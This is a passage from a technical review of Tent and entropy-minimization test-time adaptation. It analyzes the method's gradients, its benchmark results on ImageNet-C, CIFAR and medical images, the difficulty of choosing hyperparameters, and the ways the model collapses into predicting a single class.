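| 0.1 | −2.303 | −1.405 | +0.140 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. The three gradients sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

The sign of each gradient depends only on $\log p_k+H$, which is positive when $p_k>e^{-H}$. Descent therefore raises the logit of every class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and lowers the logit of every class below it. In the example, this threshold is 0.407. Its reciprocal, $e^{H}$, is the effective number of classes over which the model spreads its probability, and it equals $m$ when the probability is split evenly among $m$ classes.

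More than one class can be above the threshold. With probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the threshold is about 0.387, so descent raises the first two logits equally. This reduces the entropy by lowering the third class's probability, but the first two classes stay tied. A class above the threshold can also lose probability. With probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is about 0.389 and the second logit rises slightly, but the first rises much faster, so the second class's probability falls.

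The gradient is zero when the prediction is uniform or assigns probability 1 to a single class. In the uniform case, $\log p_k=-\log C=-H$, so every term is zero. In the other case, $H=0$ and the predicted class has $\log 1=0$, while the factor $p_k$ makes the other terms zero. The gradient is small near these extremes. Its largest component is about 0.007 for the prediction (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and about 0.09 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). With only two classes, the gradient is largest when the more likely class has a probability of about 0.82.

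The formula does not use the true label. If the second class in the table were correct, a cross-entropy step would raise its logit strongly, whereas the entropy step lowers it.

In practice, Tent can't move an image's logits directly. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the logits back to the outputs $y_{nchw}$ of each normalization layer, and the gradients for channel $c$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_c}=\sum_{n,h,w}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{nchw}}\,\hat{x}_{nchw},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_c}=\sum_{n,h,w}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{nchw}}.$$

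Both sums run over all images in the batch, so each scale and shift moves in the direction that lowers the entropy of the batch as a whole.

### Why one input is not enough

Wang and colleagues point out that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution: assign all the probability to the class that already scores highest. This makes the model more confident without changing its answer. Almost any parameter change that widens the gap between the top score and the rest will do this, whether or not it corrects for a corruption such as fog.

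Sharing the parameters across a batch makes this harder. A change that lowers the prediction entropy for one image may raise it for another, so the summed gradient points toward changes that lower it for many images at once. One such change would be to undo an effect that fog has on all of them.

Sharing the scales and shifts across a batch doesn't remove the trivial solution. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 of these parameters, and a batch of 64 images gives only 64 predictions to constrain them. A model that confidently assigns every image to the same class has a mean entropy near zero on any batch, and changing only the scales and shifts can produce such a model. If every scale is zero, each normalization layer outputs a constant, so every image gets the same scores, and suitable shifts can then put one class far ahead. Tent probably avoids this collapse mainly because it starts from trained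 parameters, takes small steps and sees new images at each step, but the model still collapses when these protections are too weak.

A single image can be enough for adaptation if it requires many predictions. Wang and colleagues also tested Tent on semantic segmentation, in which the model classifies every pixel. They applied a network trained on street scenes from a video game to real street photographs. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 28.8 percent without adaptation, 31.4 percent with recomputed statistics and 35.8 percent with Tent. When they adapted to one image at a time, taking ten steps and then resetting the model, the overlap was 36.4 percent.

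### Tent's results and later tests

On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0 percent online, compared with 49.9 percent for recomputation alone. This is a relative reduction of about 12 percent, although Wang and colleagues report 18 percent in their text. The 44.0 percent error was the best published result on the benchmark at the time. The strongest competitors changed the original training. Training on adversarial noise gave an error of 50.2 percent, and training on both adversarial noise and stylized images gave 47.4 percent. Tent did better than adversarial-noise training on every type of corruption except noise.

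Wang and colleagues adapted offline on smaller datasets. For the digit experiments, they took a network trained on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, and tested it on three other digit collections. The table gives error rates in percent, for the CIFAR sets at the highest severity and for the digit sets after one pass over the test data.

| Test data | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
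|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| MNIST | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| MNIST-M | 39.7 | 39.7 | 37.0 |
| USPS | 19.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

On both CIFAR sets, Tent also had lower error than test-time training and two domain-adaptation methods that train on labeled source data. The best of these three had an error of 16.7 percent on CIFAR-10-C and 38.9 percent on CIFAR-100-C. Source data helped more on MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. One of the domain-adaptation methods had an error of 22.2 percent there.

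The new statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement on CIFAR-10-C. In a recent replication, Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent online on CIFAR-10-C with a larger network and found an even smaller contribution from the gradient steps. Tent raised accuracy over recomputation alone from 79.6 to 81.4 percent at the highest severity and from 90.4 to 90.9 percent at the lowest. Tent was less accurate than the unadapted network in six of the 75 conditions, compared with seven for recomputation alone.

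Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that they have not established a ranking of the methods, because the confidence intervals for the average gains overlap. That seems too cautious about Tent and recomputation. The intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave much more room for improvement than others. Both methods were tested under the same 75 conditions, so a paired comparison would remove that variation. Tent is also ahead on average at all five severities and in all four families of corruption, though usually by only one or two points.

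The gradient steps matter much more when recomputing the statistics helps little. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, applied entropy minimization to the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Recomputation had barely changed its unadapted mCE of 51.7, but entropy minimization lowered it to 40.8. It also lowered the mCE of a much larger network, EfficientNet-L2, from 28.3 to 23.0. Choosing a good pretrained network therefore now reduces error on ImageNet-C far more than Tent did on ResNet-50, and entropy minimization can still reduce it further.

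### Which parameters to update

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of Tent by removing or replacing them. Keeping the source statistics and updating only the scales and shifts increased the error, sometimes so much that the method no longer outperformed recomputing the statistics alone. Updating only the network's last layer helped at first, but accuracy declined as optimization continued. Updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model.

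In one experiment, though, updating more of the network helped. The experiment used VisDA-C, a benchmark of 12 object classes with computer renderings as source images and real scenes as target images. Standard Tent reduced the error from 56.1 to 45.6 percent, and updating every layer except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best choice of parameters may depend on the architecture, the loss and the shift. Rescaling existing channels may not be enough to correct for the changes in shape and texture between renderings and photographs.

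Rusak and colleagues confirm that for large convolutional networks, updating only the scales and shifts works better than updating all the weights. They found the opposite for a small vision transformer, where adapting only the scale and shift layers lowered the mCE from 62.3 to 51.8, and adapting all the weights lowered it to 43.5. But they adapted the transformer with a different self-supervised loss, DINO, which had also been used to pretrain it, so the result doesn't show that entropy minimization would be safe when updating all the weights.

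To test whether Tent only fits the particular images it adapts to, Wang and colleagues adapted on one set of target images and measured the error on another. When the sets were the same size, the error was within 0.1 percentage points of the error after adapting on the test images themselves. Adapting on a larger set reduced the error on CIFAR-100-C from 37.3 to 34.2 percent. The learned scales and shifts therefore correct something common to the whole target dataset, and more unlabeled images improve the correction.

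This correction changes features differently than recomputing the statistics does. Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy images under several treatments. Recomputing the statistics brought the features closer to those of clean images, while Tent moved them farther from the clean features and toward those of a network adapted with the true labels. Matching clean features therefore may not be the best way to classify noisy images.

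Wang and colleagues also measured how changes in entropy relate to changes in the supervised loss on CIFAR-100-C. Entropy and loss usually both fell, but the rank correlation between their changes was only 0.22. A large drop in entropy is therefore weak evidence of a large drop in loss, so it is difficult to judge from entropy alone how well adaptation is going.

### Shifts that Tent does not correct

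Tent did not help on ImageNetV2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10 collected in a similar way. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) repeated the ImageNetV2 test and used the true labels to choose Tent's learning rate and momentum. Even so, accuracy rose only from 58.7 to 58.9 percent. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs and other kinds of pictures of 126 object classes, Tent reduced accuracy from 54.7 to 52.2 percent even at the best settings they tried, with small batches of ten images.

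Tent did the most harm when Wang and colleagues reversed the digit experiment. A network trained on MNIST's plain handwritten digits misclassified 71.3 percent of SVHN's house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8 percent. One of the domain-adaptation methods, which also used the labeled source digits, reached an error rate of 38.7 percent, so the shift can be partly corrected. But a model that is wrong seven times in ten mostly reinforces its own mistakes when it becomes more confident. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested nine adaptation methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* and likewise found that their effectiveness varies greatly with the quality of the starting model.

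### Learning rate and number of steps

An operator using Tent has no target labels, so they can't choose a learning rate by comparing accuracy on labeled validation data, as a developer would in supervised learning. The number of steps also matters, because a rate that is harmless over a few hundred batches may move the parameters too far over several thousand. Zhao and colleagues call choosing settings exceedingly difficult and attribute this to the dependence between batches. Each update changes the model that processes the next batch, so the effects of a bad setting can accumulate.

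Cygert and colleagues examined how much accuracy is lost when this choice is made without labels. They ran Tent with four learning rates between about 0.000016 and 0.001, each with and without momentum, and compared several ways of choosing among the eight combinations. The images were corrupted at the highest severity and arrived in batches of ten. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Choice of learning rate and momentum | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
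|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| Lowest prediction entropy | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies of an image | 59.6 | 29.8 |
| Best accuracy on source data after adaptation | 59.9 | 28.0 |
| Best accuracy on the other benchmark | 59.6 | 31.1 |
| Best accuracy on 100 labeled test images | 59.2 | 30.3 |
| Best accuracy on all test labels | 60.2 | 31.4 |
| Median of the eight combinations | 54.5 | 28.8 |

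Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy, the quantity Tent minimizes, gave by far the worst results. A collapsed model can have the lowest entropy of all, so this rule favors failed runs. In such a run, entropy falls steadily while accuracy drops to almost nothing, so someone monitoring only entropy would think the model was improving.

The other rules usually came within a few points of the best setting on these two benchmarks. The median setting gained more than 10 points over no adaptation on ImageNet-C but less than one on CIFAR-100-C, which shows how much the choice of setting matters.

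Settings were much harder to choose for a longer stream. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times, choosing Tent's settings on the other benchmark gave an accuracy of 28.7 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the best setting. Stable settings existed, but this selection rule no longer led to one, although it had worked on the shorter stream. Of the seven methods tested, only MEMO worked with every selection rule, because it resets the model after each image and so errors don't accumulate.

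More steps are not always harmful. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with SVHN and MNIST, the error fell from 10.0 percent after one pass over the data to 8.2 percent after ten and 6.5 percent after a hundred. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent on 256 consecutive batches of severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, cycling through six types of corruption without a reset, and saw no collapse. Both experiments involved ten classes and models that classified most images correctly before adaptation. The results suggest that more steps can be safe in similar cases, but 256 batches is far fewer than a camera would process over weeks of operation.

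Rusak and colleagues are more optimistic and describe entropy minimization and related methods as robust to the choice of settings. They tuned the settings on labeled images with four kinds of corruption reserved for development in the ImageNet-C benchmark, such as speckle noise and spatter. With these settings, entropy minimization gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 51.6, compared with 53.5 for Tent as originally published. This supports their claim for cases where a developer can imitate the expected shift and label the resulting images, but it doesn't show that the same settings would suit an unexpected shift or a much longer stream.

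The same problem affects published comparisons between methods. Rusak and colleagues note that the developers of AdaContrast, a more complex adaptation method, reported that it did better than Tent on new datasets without tuning Tent's default settings for those datasets. Cygert and colleagues object that Zhao and colleagues used the test labels to choose every method's settings in their benchmark, which overstates what an operator could achieve and favors methods with more settings to tune. In Cygert and colleagues' tests, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when the labels were used to choose settings, but Tent did better than EATA under four of the five selection rules that used no target labels.

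For the roadside camera, labeling some images may be the most practical solution. Cygert and colleagues found that using 100 labeled test images to choose the setting usually gave accuracy within about one percentage point of the best setting. This is no longer fully test-time adaptation, but somebody could label 100 foggy photographs in an afternoon and also use the labels to check whether Tent was more accurate than the unadapted model.

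### The same objective for autoregressive models

Speech recognizers and language models often generate a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it, and this complicates the gradient. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive it by writing the model's entropy as the expected value of $\hat{H}(y)$, the sum of the token entropies along a sampled sequence $y$. Because the parameters $\theta$ affect both the token entropies and the probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ of sampling each sequence, the gradient has two terms:

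$$\nabla_\theta H=\mathbb{E}_y\big[\hat{H}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta\hat{H}(y)\big].$$

The policy-gradient term, on the left, makes sequences with uncertain tokens less likely, and the token-entropy term, on the right, sharpens the prediction at each position. Most earlier methods used only one of them. Huang and colleagues tested the full objective on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, taking ten steps on each utterance and then resetting. They updated only its layer-normalization parameters and chose the settings on speech from a separate collection. Across ten kinds of background noise, the average word error rate fell from 22.5 to 20.8 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for the common shortcut of using only the token-entropy term on a single transcription. Replacing the random samples with the most probable transcriptions found by beam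 search lowered the average to 19.2 percent. Some of this gain may come from the search itself, because beam search without adaptation also reduced errors considerably. For Gaussian noise, it lowered the error rate from 27.4 to 24.7 percent, while adaptation reached 23.2 percent. For Polish speech, beam search alone did better than adaptation, at 22.1 percent against 23.2.

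## Why lower entropy can mean fewer errors, and when it does not

The usual argument for expecting lower prediction entropy to bring fewer errors has three premises:

- Confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones.
- The inputs of each class form a cluster, and few inputs lie between the clusters.
- All inputs pass through the same parameters, so a change that suits the easy inputs also corrects the hard ones.

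Wang and colleagues support the premise about confidence with measurements on CIFAR-100-C. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and loss. But these measurements compare different images under a fixed model, whereas Tent changes the model, so they do not show that making a model more confident reduces its errors.

A classifier is least confident near its decision boundary, so its average entropy is high when the boundary runs through a dense group of inputs and low when it runs through a sparse region. If the classes are also separated by sparse regions, which is the *cluster assumption*, lowering the entropy moves the boundary toward where the classes separate. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed this use of unlabeled data in 2004, in work on training with few labels. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) credits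 them with the first demonstration that minimizing entropy can improve a classifier's accuracy. Their classifier also had some labeled examples, which tied each cluster to its class. At test time there are no labels, so only the starting model can tie clusters to classes.

### A boundary in one dimension

A small example shows how the premises work together and how they fail. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the classifier gives the right-hand class the probability

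$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the boundary. In the source data, the two classes are equally common, with centers at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the boundary is at 0. At test time, every input shifts to the right by the same amount. Gradient descent on the mean entropy can change only $b$. (Tent keeps its final classifier fixed and moves the features instead, but raising $b$ by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering every $x$ by 0.1.)

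Writing $u=10(x-b)$, the derivative of one input's entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial b}=10\,u\,p(1-p).$$

This is positive for an input to the right of the boundary, so descent lowers $b$ and the boundary moves left. For an input on the left, the boundary moves right. Each input therefore moves the boundary away from itself, most strongly at a distance of about 0.15 and hardly at all at 0.8. For a steep boundary, the mean entropy is approximately $\frac{\pi^2}{3k}\,q(b)$, where $k$ is the steepness (10 here) and $q(b)$ is the density of inputs at the boundary. Descent therefore moves the boundary toward lower density.

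Now compare a shift of 0.6 with a shift of 1.4.

| | Centers at −0.4 and 1.6 | Centers at 0.4 and 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand class misclassified at the start | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Total error at the start | 4.6% | 45.4% |
| Mean entropy at the start | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Movement of the boundary | right, to 0.6 | left, without limit |
| Total error at the end | 0.04% | 50% |
| Mean entropy at the end | 0.009 | approaches 0 |

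With the smaller shift, the boundary starts on the right-hand slope of the left cluster. Inputs are almost four times as dense 0.15 to its left as 0.15 to its right, so the net push is to the right and the boundary settles in the gap. Easy inputs can thereby correct the model's predictions on hard ones. For example, the model at first gives the wrong class a probability of 0.73 for an input at 0.1 from the left-hand class, and this input's own gradient pushes the boundary the wrong way. But its neighbors' gradients outweigh it, and once the boundary reaches 0.6, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.993.

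With the larger shift, the boundary starts on the left-hand slope of the same cluster. The net push is now to the left, where hardly any inputs can stop it. The classifier ends up assigning every input to the right-hand class, so it misclassifies the few left-hand-class inputs that it got right at the start.

Both cases start with the same mean entropy, so an operator can't use it to tell which one they are in. The collapsed classifier also ends with lower entropy than the successful one. Even with the smaller shift, entropy has only a local minimum when the boundary is in the gap, and a step large enough to carry the boundary past the left cluster would cause collapse. With small steps, descent succeeds if the boundary starts between the two cluster centers, which in this example means the model initially classifies more than half of each class correctly.

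Recomputing the statistics first would solve both cases without a gradient step. Subtracting the mean of the test inputs puts the two centers at equal distances on either side of 0, with the boundary in the gap between them. This may partly explain why Tent did worse when Wang and colleagues kept the source statistics. The correction requires the two classes to be equally common, because otherwise the mean would not lie halfway between their centers.

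The example also keeps the steepness fixed. If gradient descent could increase the steepness, entropy would fall without any change in the answers. Press and colleagues cite an earlier toy experiment in which entropy minimization failed in this way, by enlarging the logits. They argue that most test-time methods avoid the problem because they don't train the final layer. This seems to protect them only partly, since larger scales in the last normalization layers can also enlarge the logits.

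### Entropy as a self-labeled training loss

Another argument for entropy starts from the loss used in training. In *Test Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) searched a wide class of functions for the best test-time loss using meta-learning, in which an optimizer chooses the loss itself. The resulting loss was very similar to Tent's softmax entropy with the logits divided by a constant called the temperature. They explain this with *conjugate pseudo-labels*, which Wang and Wibisono (2022) set out in general form in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*.

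Many training losses have the form

$$\ell(z,y)=f(z)-y^\top z,$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits and $y$ is the label as a vector, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For cross-entropy, $f(z)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the log-sum-exp of the logits. For a given label vector, the loss is smallest where its gradient with respect to $z$ is zero, which is where $y=\nabla f(z)$. Without a label, one can use this equation in reverse. Treat the current logits as if training had already made them optimal, and compute the label for which that would be true:

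$$\hat y=\nabla f(z).$$

For log-sum-exp, the derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the softmax probability $p_k$. The conjugate pseudo-label is therefore the model's own probability vector. Putting it into the training loss gives

$$f(z)-\hat y^\top z=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-\sum_k p_kz_k.$$

Since $\log p_k=z_k-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the probabilities sum to 1, the right-hand side equals $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is the prediction entropy. For a model trained with cross-entropy, Tent's loss is therefore the training loss with the model's own probabilities used as labels.

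The gradient has to pass through these labels, because all of Tent's learning signal comes from the way they change with the logits. If we held $\hat y$ fixed at the current probabilities, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits would be $p-\hat y=0$ and the model would learn nothing.

A *hard* pseudo-label assigns probability 1 to the highest-scoring class, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is $p-\hat y$. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this is −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, compared with −0.232, +0.092 and +0.140 for entropy. Training on the hard label therefore lowers the runner-up's logit most. Minimizing entropy lowers the least likely class's logit most and the runner-up's less, which may help when the runner-up is the true class. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on confident hard pseudo-labels gave an error of 15.7 percent on CIFAR-10-C and 41.2 percent on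 CIFAR-100-C, compared with 14.3 and 37.3 percent for Tent.

The same method produces a different objective for a model trained with a different loss. With squared error and a linear score $w^\top x$, the pseudo-label is the score itself and the self-labeled loss is $-\tfrac12(w^\top x)^2$. Softmax entropy would be the wrong choice for such a model on this account.

Wang and Wibisono analyze when these objectives find a good classifier. Their data come from two equally likely classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and each input is drawn from a normal distribution around $\mu$ or $-\mu$. The best linear classifier points in the direction of $\mu$. With squared error and conjugate labels, one step is

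$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(w^\top x)\,x.$$

If the noise has variance $s^2$ in every direction, each step multiplies the part of $w$ along $\mu$ by $1+\eta(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+s^2)$ on average, and the rest by $1+\eta s^2$. The part along $\mu$ therefore grows faster, and the direction of $w$ converges exponentially fast to that of $\mu$. With hard labels, the part along $\mu$ stops growing, and $w$ can keep pointing in the wrong direction.

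This result gives Tent limited support. Wang and Wibisono prove that hard labels fail for data without noise, where every $w$ with a positive component along $\mu$ already classifies perfectly, so the wrong direction causes no errors. For logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, they prove that hard and conjugate labels both reach the optimal direction, at a similar slow rate. The analysis therefore doesn't explain why entropy does better than hard labels for networks trained with cross-entropy.

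The proofs also assume that the starting classifier is better than random guessing on the new data. This assumption is necessary because the loss $-\tfrac12(w^\top x)^2$ has the same value for $w$ and $-w$, so a classifier that gets every answer wrong has the same loss as one that gets every answer right.

### Learning from misclassified images

Press and colleagues tested whether Tent relies mainly on images that the model already classifies correctly, as it should if the premise about confidence were the main reason for its success. They took ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at the middle severity, set some aside for measuring accuracy, and removed from the rest every image that the model classified correctly at the start. After at most 1,000 steps of Tent on the remaining images, accuracy on the held-out set had risen by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 points when they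 kept all the images.

They then removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten highest-scoring classes, and accuracy still rose by 7.88 points. The images the model had initially classified correctly made up 45 percent of the dataset and had an average entropy of 1.85, while the average for all images was 2.84. The misclassified images must therefore have averaged about 3.65, the entropy of an even split among about 38 classes. So Tent improved accuracy nearly as much using images on which the model's predictions were wrong and very uncertain.

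The interpretation of these gains depends on which normalization statistics the model started with. If it started with source statistics, much of the gain could come from recomputing them, which would work about as well on misclassified images because they contain the same noise. Press and colleagues do not specify which statistics their pretrained model used, but its starting accuracy of 45 percent is almost the same as the 45.5 percent that Mehrbod and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 with recomputed statistics on the same noise at the same severity. The pretrained model therefore probably already used recomputed statistics, in which case the gains come from the entropy gradient.

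The one-dimensional example can't reproduce this result. With the smaller shift, removing all the correctly classified inputs would leave only the part of the left cluster that lies to the right of the boundary, and those inputs would push the boundary the wrong way. A network with 1,000 classes and thousands of scale and shift parameters can improve in other ways. Images that the network misclassifies at the start can also become correctly classified after a few steps, and from then on their gradients reinforce the correct class. Press and colleagues did not measure how many images changed in this way.

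The result is for one type of noise at one severity, with a model that was right almost half the time. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that images the model initially classified correctly are not essential. Press and colleagues got similar results when they removed the images with the lowest entropy, which casts some doubt on methods that learn only from confident images.

### Tighter clusters in success and in failure

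Press and colleagues looked for a better explanation in the network's embeddings, the feature vectors that the final layer classifies. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on each of many sets of corrupted images. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the turning point varied between datasets.

Press and colleagues tracked two quantities through both phases, using images from 16 broad categories. The *silhouette score* measures how much closer an embedding is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, so it rises as clusters become tighter and better separated. The *shift distance* measures how far the clusters are from the embeddings of clean images. To compute it, they paired each cluster center with the average embedding of one class of clean images, choosing the pairing that minimized the average distance.

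The silhouette score rose in more than 98 percent of cases, including the phase when accuracy fell. In the first phase, datasets with larger increases in the score also had larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70. The shift distance barely changed in the first phase but grew in the second, where its changes had a correlation of −0.79 with changes in accuracy. Tent therefore seems to improve accuracy while it tightens clusters that stay near the right classes, and to reduce accuracy once the clusters move away from those classes.

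These are correlations between datasets, so they don't prove that the movement causes the errors. They also appear to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that Tent moved features farther from those of clean images while accuracy improved. But that finding comes from comparing features of noisy and clean images, while the correlations come from comparing cluster centers with class averages. Individual features could move far while the class averages stay close to where the classifier expects them.

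Press and colleagues explain the two phases by comparing Tent to expectation-maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters. In Tent, the forward pass makes the assignments and the gradient step updates the parameters. Unlike the data points in ordinary clustering, Tent's embeddings move during this process. In a toy version with movable points, each point moved to the right cluster when the starting centers were good. When the centers were shifted, the clusters looked good at first but then merged points from different classes.

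### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

An operator can't use the shift distance to decide when to stop adapting, because calculating it requires clean source images. Press and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate the *unadapted* model's accuracy without source images at test time. They reasoned that minimizing entropy will change few predictions if a dataset's embeddings already form good clusters, and many if they cluster poorly.

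The method records the model's predictions on 1,000 images and then adapts the model for 1,000 steps with RDumb, a Tent variant that skips some images and resets the model at regular intervals. It then adds up the changed predictions:

$$\mathrm{WF}=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction } i \text{ changed}]\;c_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is the percentile rank of the model's original confidence in image $i$, so a confident prediction that changes counts for more than a hesitant one. A quadratic curve converts this sum, the *weighted flips*, into an accuracy in percent:

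$$\text{accuracy}\approx0.00036\,\mathrm{WF}^2-0.32\,\mathrm{WF}+75.66.$$

The estimate is about 76 percent when no predictions change and about 26 percent when the weighted sum is 200. Press and colleagues fitted the curve to labeled ImageNet validation images and to labeled images with a few corruptions reserved for development. So the method needs labels, but not from the new conditions.

Across 23 datasets, the weighted-flips estimates for a ResNet-50 were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. The earlier method was more accurate on ImageNet-C itself (2.23 against 4.79 points), but weighted flips did better overall because its errors were smaller on more unusual datasets. Its largest error was 21.6 points, on ImageNet-A. The same curve also worked for several other architectures, although refitting it for a vision transformer reduced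 the average error on ten of the datasets from 6.6 to 4.2 points.

The method works poorly on CIFAR-10, where adaptation usually changed no more than five predictions per dataset and a refitted curve was off by 16.6 points. Press and colleagues call CIFAR-10 an outlier and mention earlier work in which Tent's accuracy on it did not decline even after 100 million images. Tent's long-run stability on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence that it will be stable on a harder task.

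For the roadside camera, an estimate that is typically off by about 6 points could show that fog has cut the model's accuracy in half, but not which of two learning rates is better when the resulting accuracies differ by a point or two.

### Equal entropy and unequal accuracy

In the one-dimensional example, two starting points had the same entropy but very different errors. Adapted networks can also end a run with the same entropy but different errors. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted the same model five times on severely zoom-blurred images, changing only the random seed.

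| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The run with the lowest entropy was more than 10 points less accurate than the most accurate run. Across the five runs, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was about 0.1, though five runs are too few to estimate it well. Shamsi and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning the objective doesn't determine which of many solutions the model reaches.

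If a model swapped two class labels in all its predictions, every entropy would stay the same, so entropy alone cannot show whether the labels are correct. Minimizing entropy favors confident groupings, and only the source parameters connect each group to its correct label.

The five runs moved the normalization parameters in largely similar directions. The parameters ended an average distance of 0.92 from their source values, and two runs ended an average of 0.51 apart. If the runs had moved in unrelated directions, they would have ended about 1.3 apart. The remaining differences were still enough to change accuracy by up to 12 points.

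Shamsi and colleagues ran this test with DeYO rather than plain Tent, and adapted on one image at a time. DeYO also selects images by checking whether a prediction changes when an alteration destroys the object's shape. Single-image updates are noisy, so the spread between seeds would probably be smaller with larger batches. The conclusion about entropy holds whatever caused the spread, because final entropy did not distinguish the good runs from the bad ones.

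As a remedy, they also tested adapting several sets of normalization parameters from the same source model and averaging their predictions. They added a penalty that discourages the sets from responding to the same input features. They report improvements of 2 to 3 points over existing methods when adapting on single images. The improvement is consistent with different low-entropy solutions making partly different mistakes, but it is small compared with the 12-point gap between the best and worst seeds.

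### Merged clusters in medical images

The larger shift in the one-dimensional example resembles a failure that Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) studied on real data in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognize tumors in breast-tissue images from one hospital and applied it to images from others, which used different stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. They also tested an ImageNet classifier on corrupted photographs. For each dataset, they compared how often the model predicted each class before and after minimizing entropy.

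| Test data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Nielen and colleagues use the term *prediction bias* when a model predicts some classes more often than others. They argue that the shift moves part of one class's cluster across the fixed decision boundary, where it merges with another class's cluster. Minimizing entropy then tightens the merged group instead of separating it. With each step, the model predicts the dominant class more often, until it predicts almost nothing else.

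The hospital figures fit the condition that more than half of each class must be correct. At Hospital 5, the model labeled only 15.0 percent of samples as tumors, although 50.4 percent were, so it recognized at most 30 percent of the tumors. At Hospital 4, where adaptation brought the predicted shares closer to the true ones, it could have recognized up to 74 percent.

In fog, the unadapted network labeled a quarter of all images as geysers, presumably because a foggy photograph resembles one full of steam. This result is worrying for the roadside camera, but it may not apply to every network. Nielen and colleagues used group normalization, which has no stored statistics to recompute. A batch-normalization network would subtract the mean effect of the fog before the first gradient step, which could remove much of the bias.

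Averages can hide such failures. Tent raised the ResNet's average accuracy over all pairs of hospitals slightly, from 87.4 to 87.9 percent, but for a substantial share of the pairs, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so a model that always predicts "normal" scores exactly 50 percent.

To test whether prediction bias causes the collapse, Nielen and colleagues changed the loss so that it counteracts the bias and nothing else. If $\hat P_k$ is the recent share of predictions for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, they multiply the entropy of each image predicted as class $k$ by

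$$\frac{1}{K\,\hat P_k}.$$

At Hospital 5, the initial weights would be about 0.59 for an image predicted as normal and 3.3 for one predicted as a tumor. The same change would also fix the one-dimensional example with the larger shift. About 95 percent of the inputs in that example start to the right of the boundary, so each input on the left would get about 21 times the weight of one on the right. This would reverse the net push on the boundary and move it toward the gap.

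With this loss, the ResNet's average accuracy on the hospital data rose to 96.5 percent, and none of the pairs collapsed. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, accuracy reached 48.8 percent, compared with 32.2 for Tent and 31.4 without adaptation. On brain scans, however, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 37.2 to 36.5 percent. The weights are also based on the assumption that all classes should be about equally common, and Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can perform worse when they are not.

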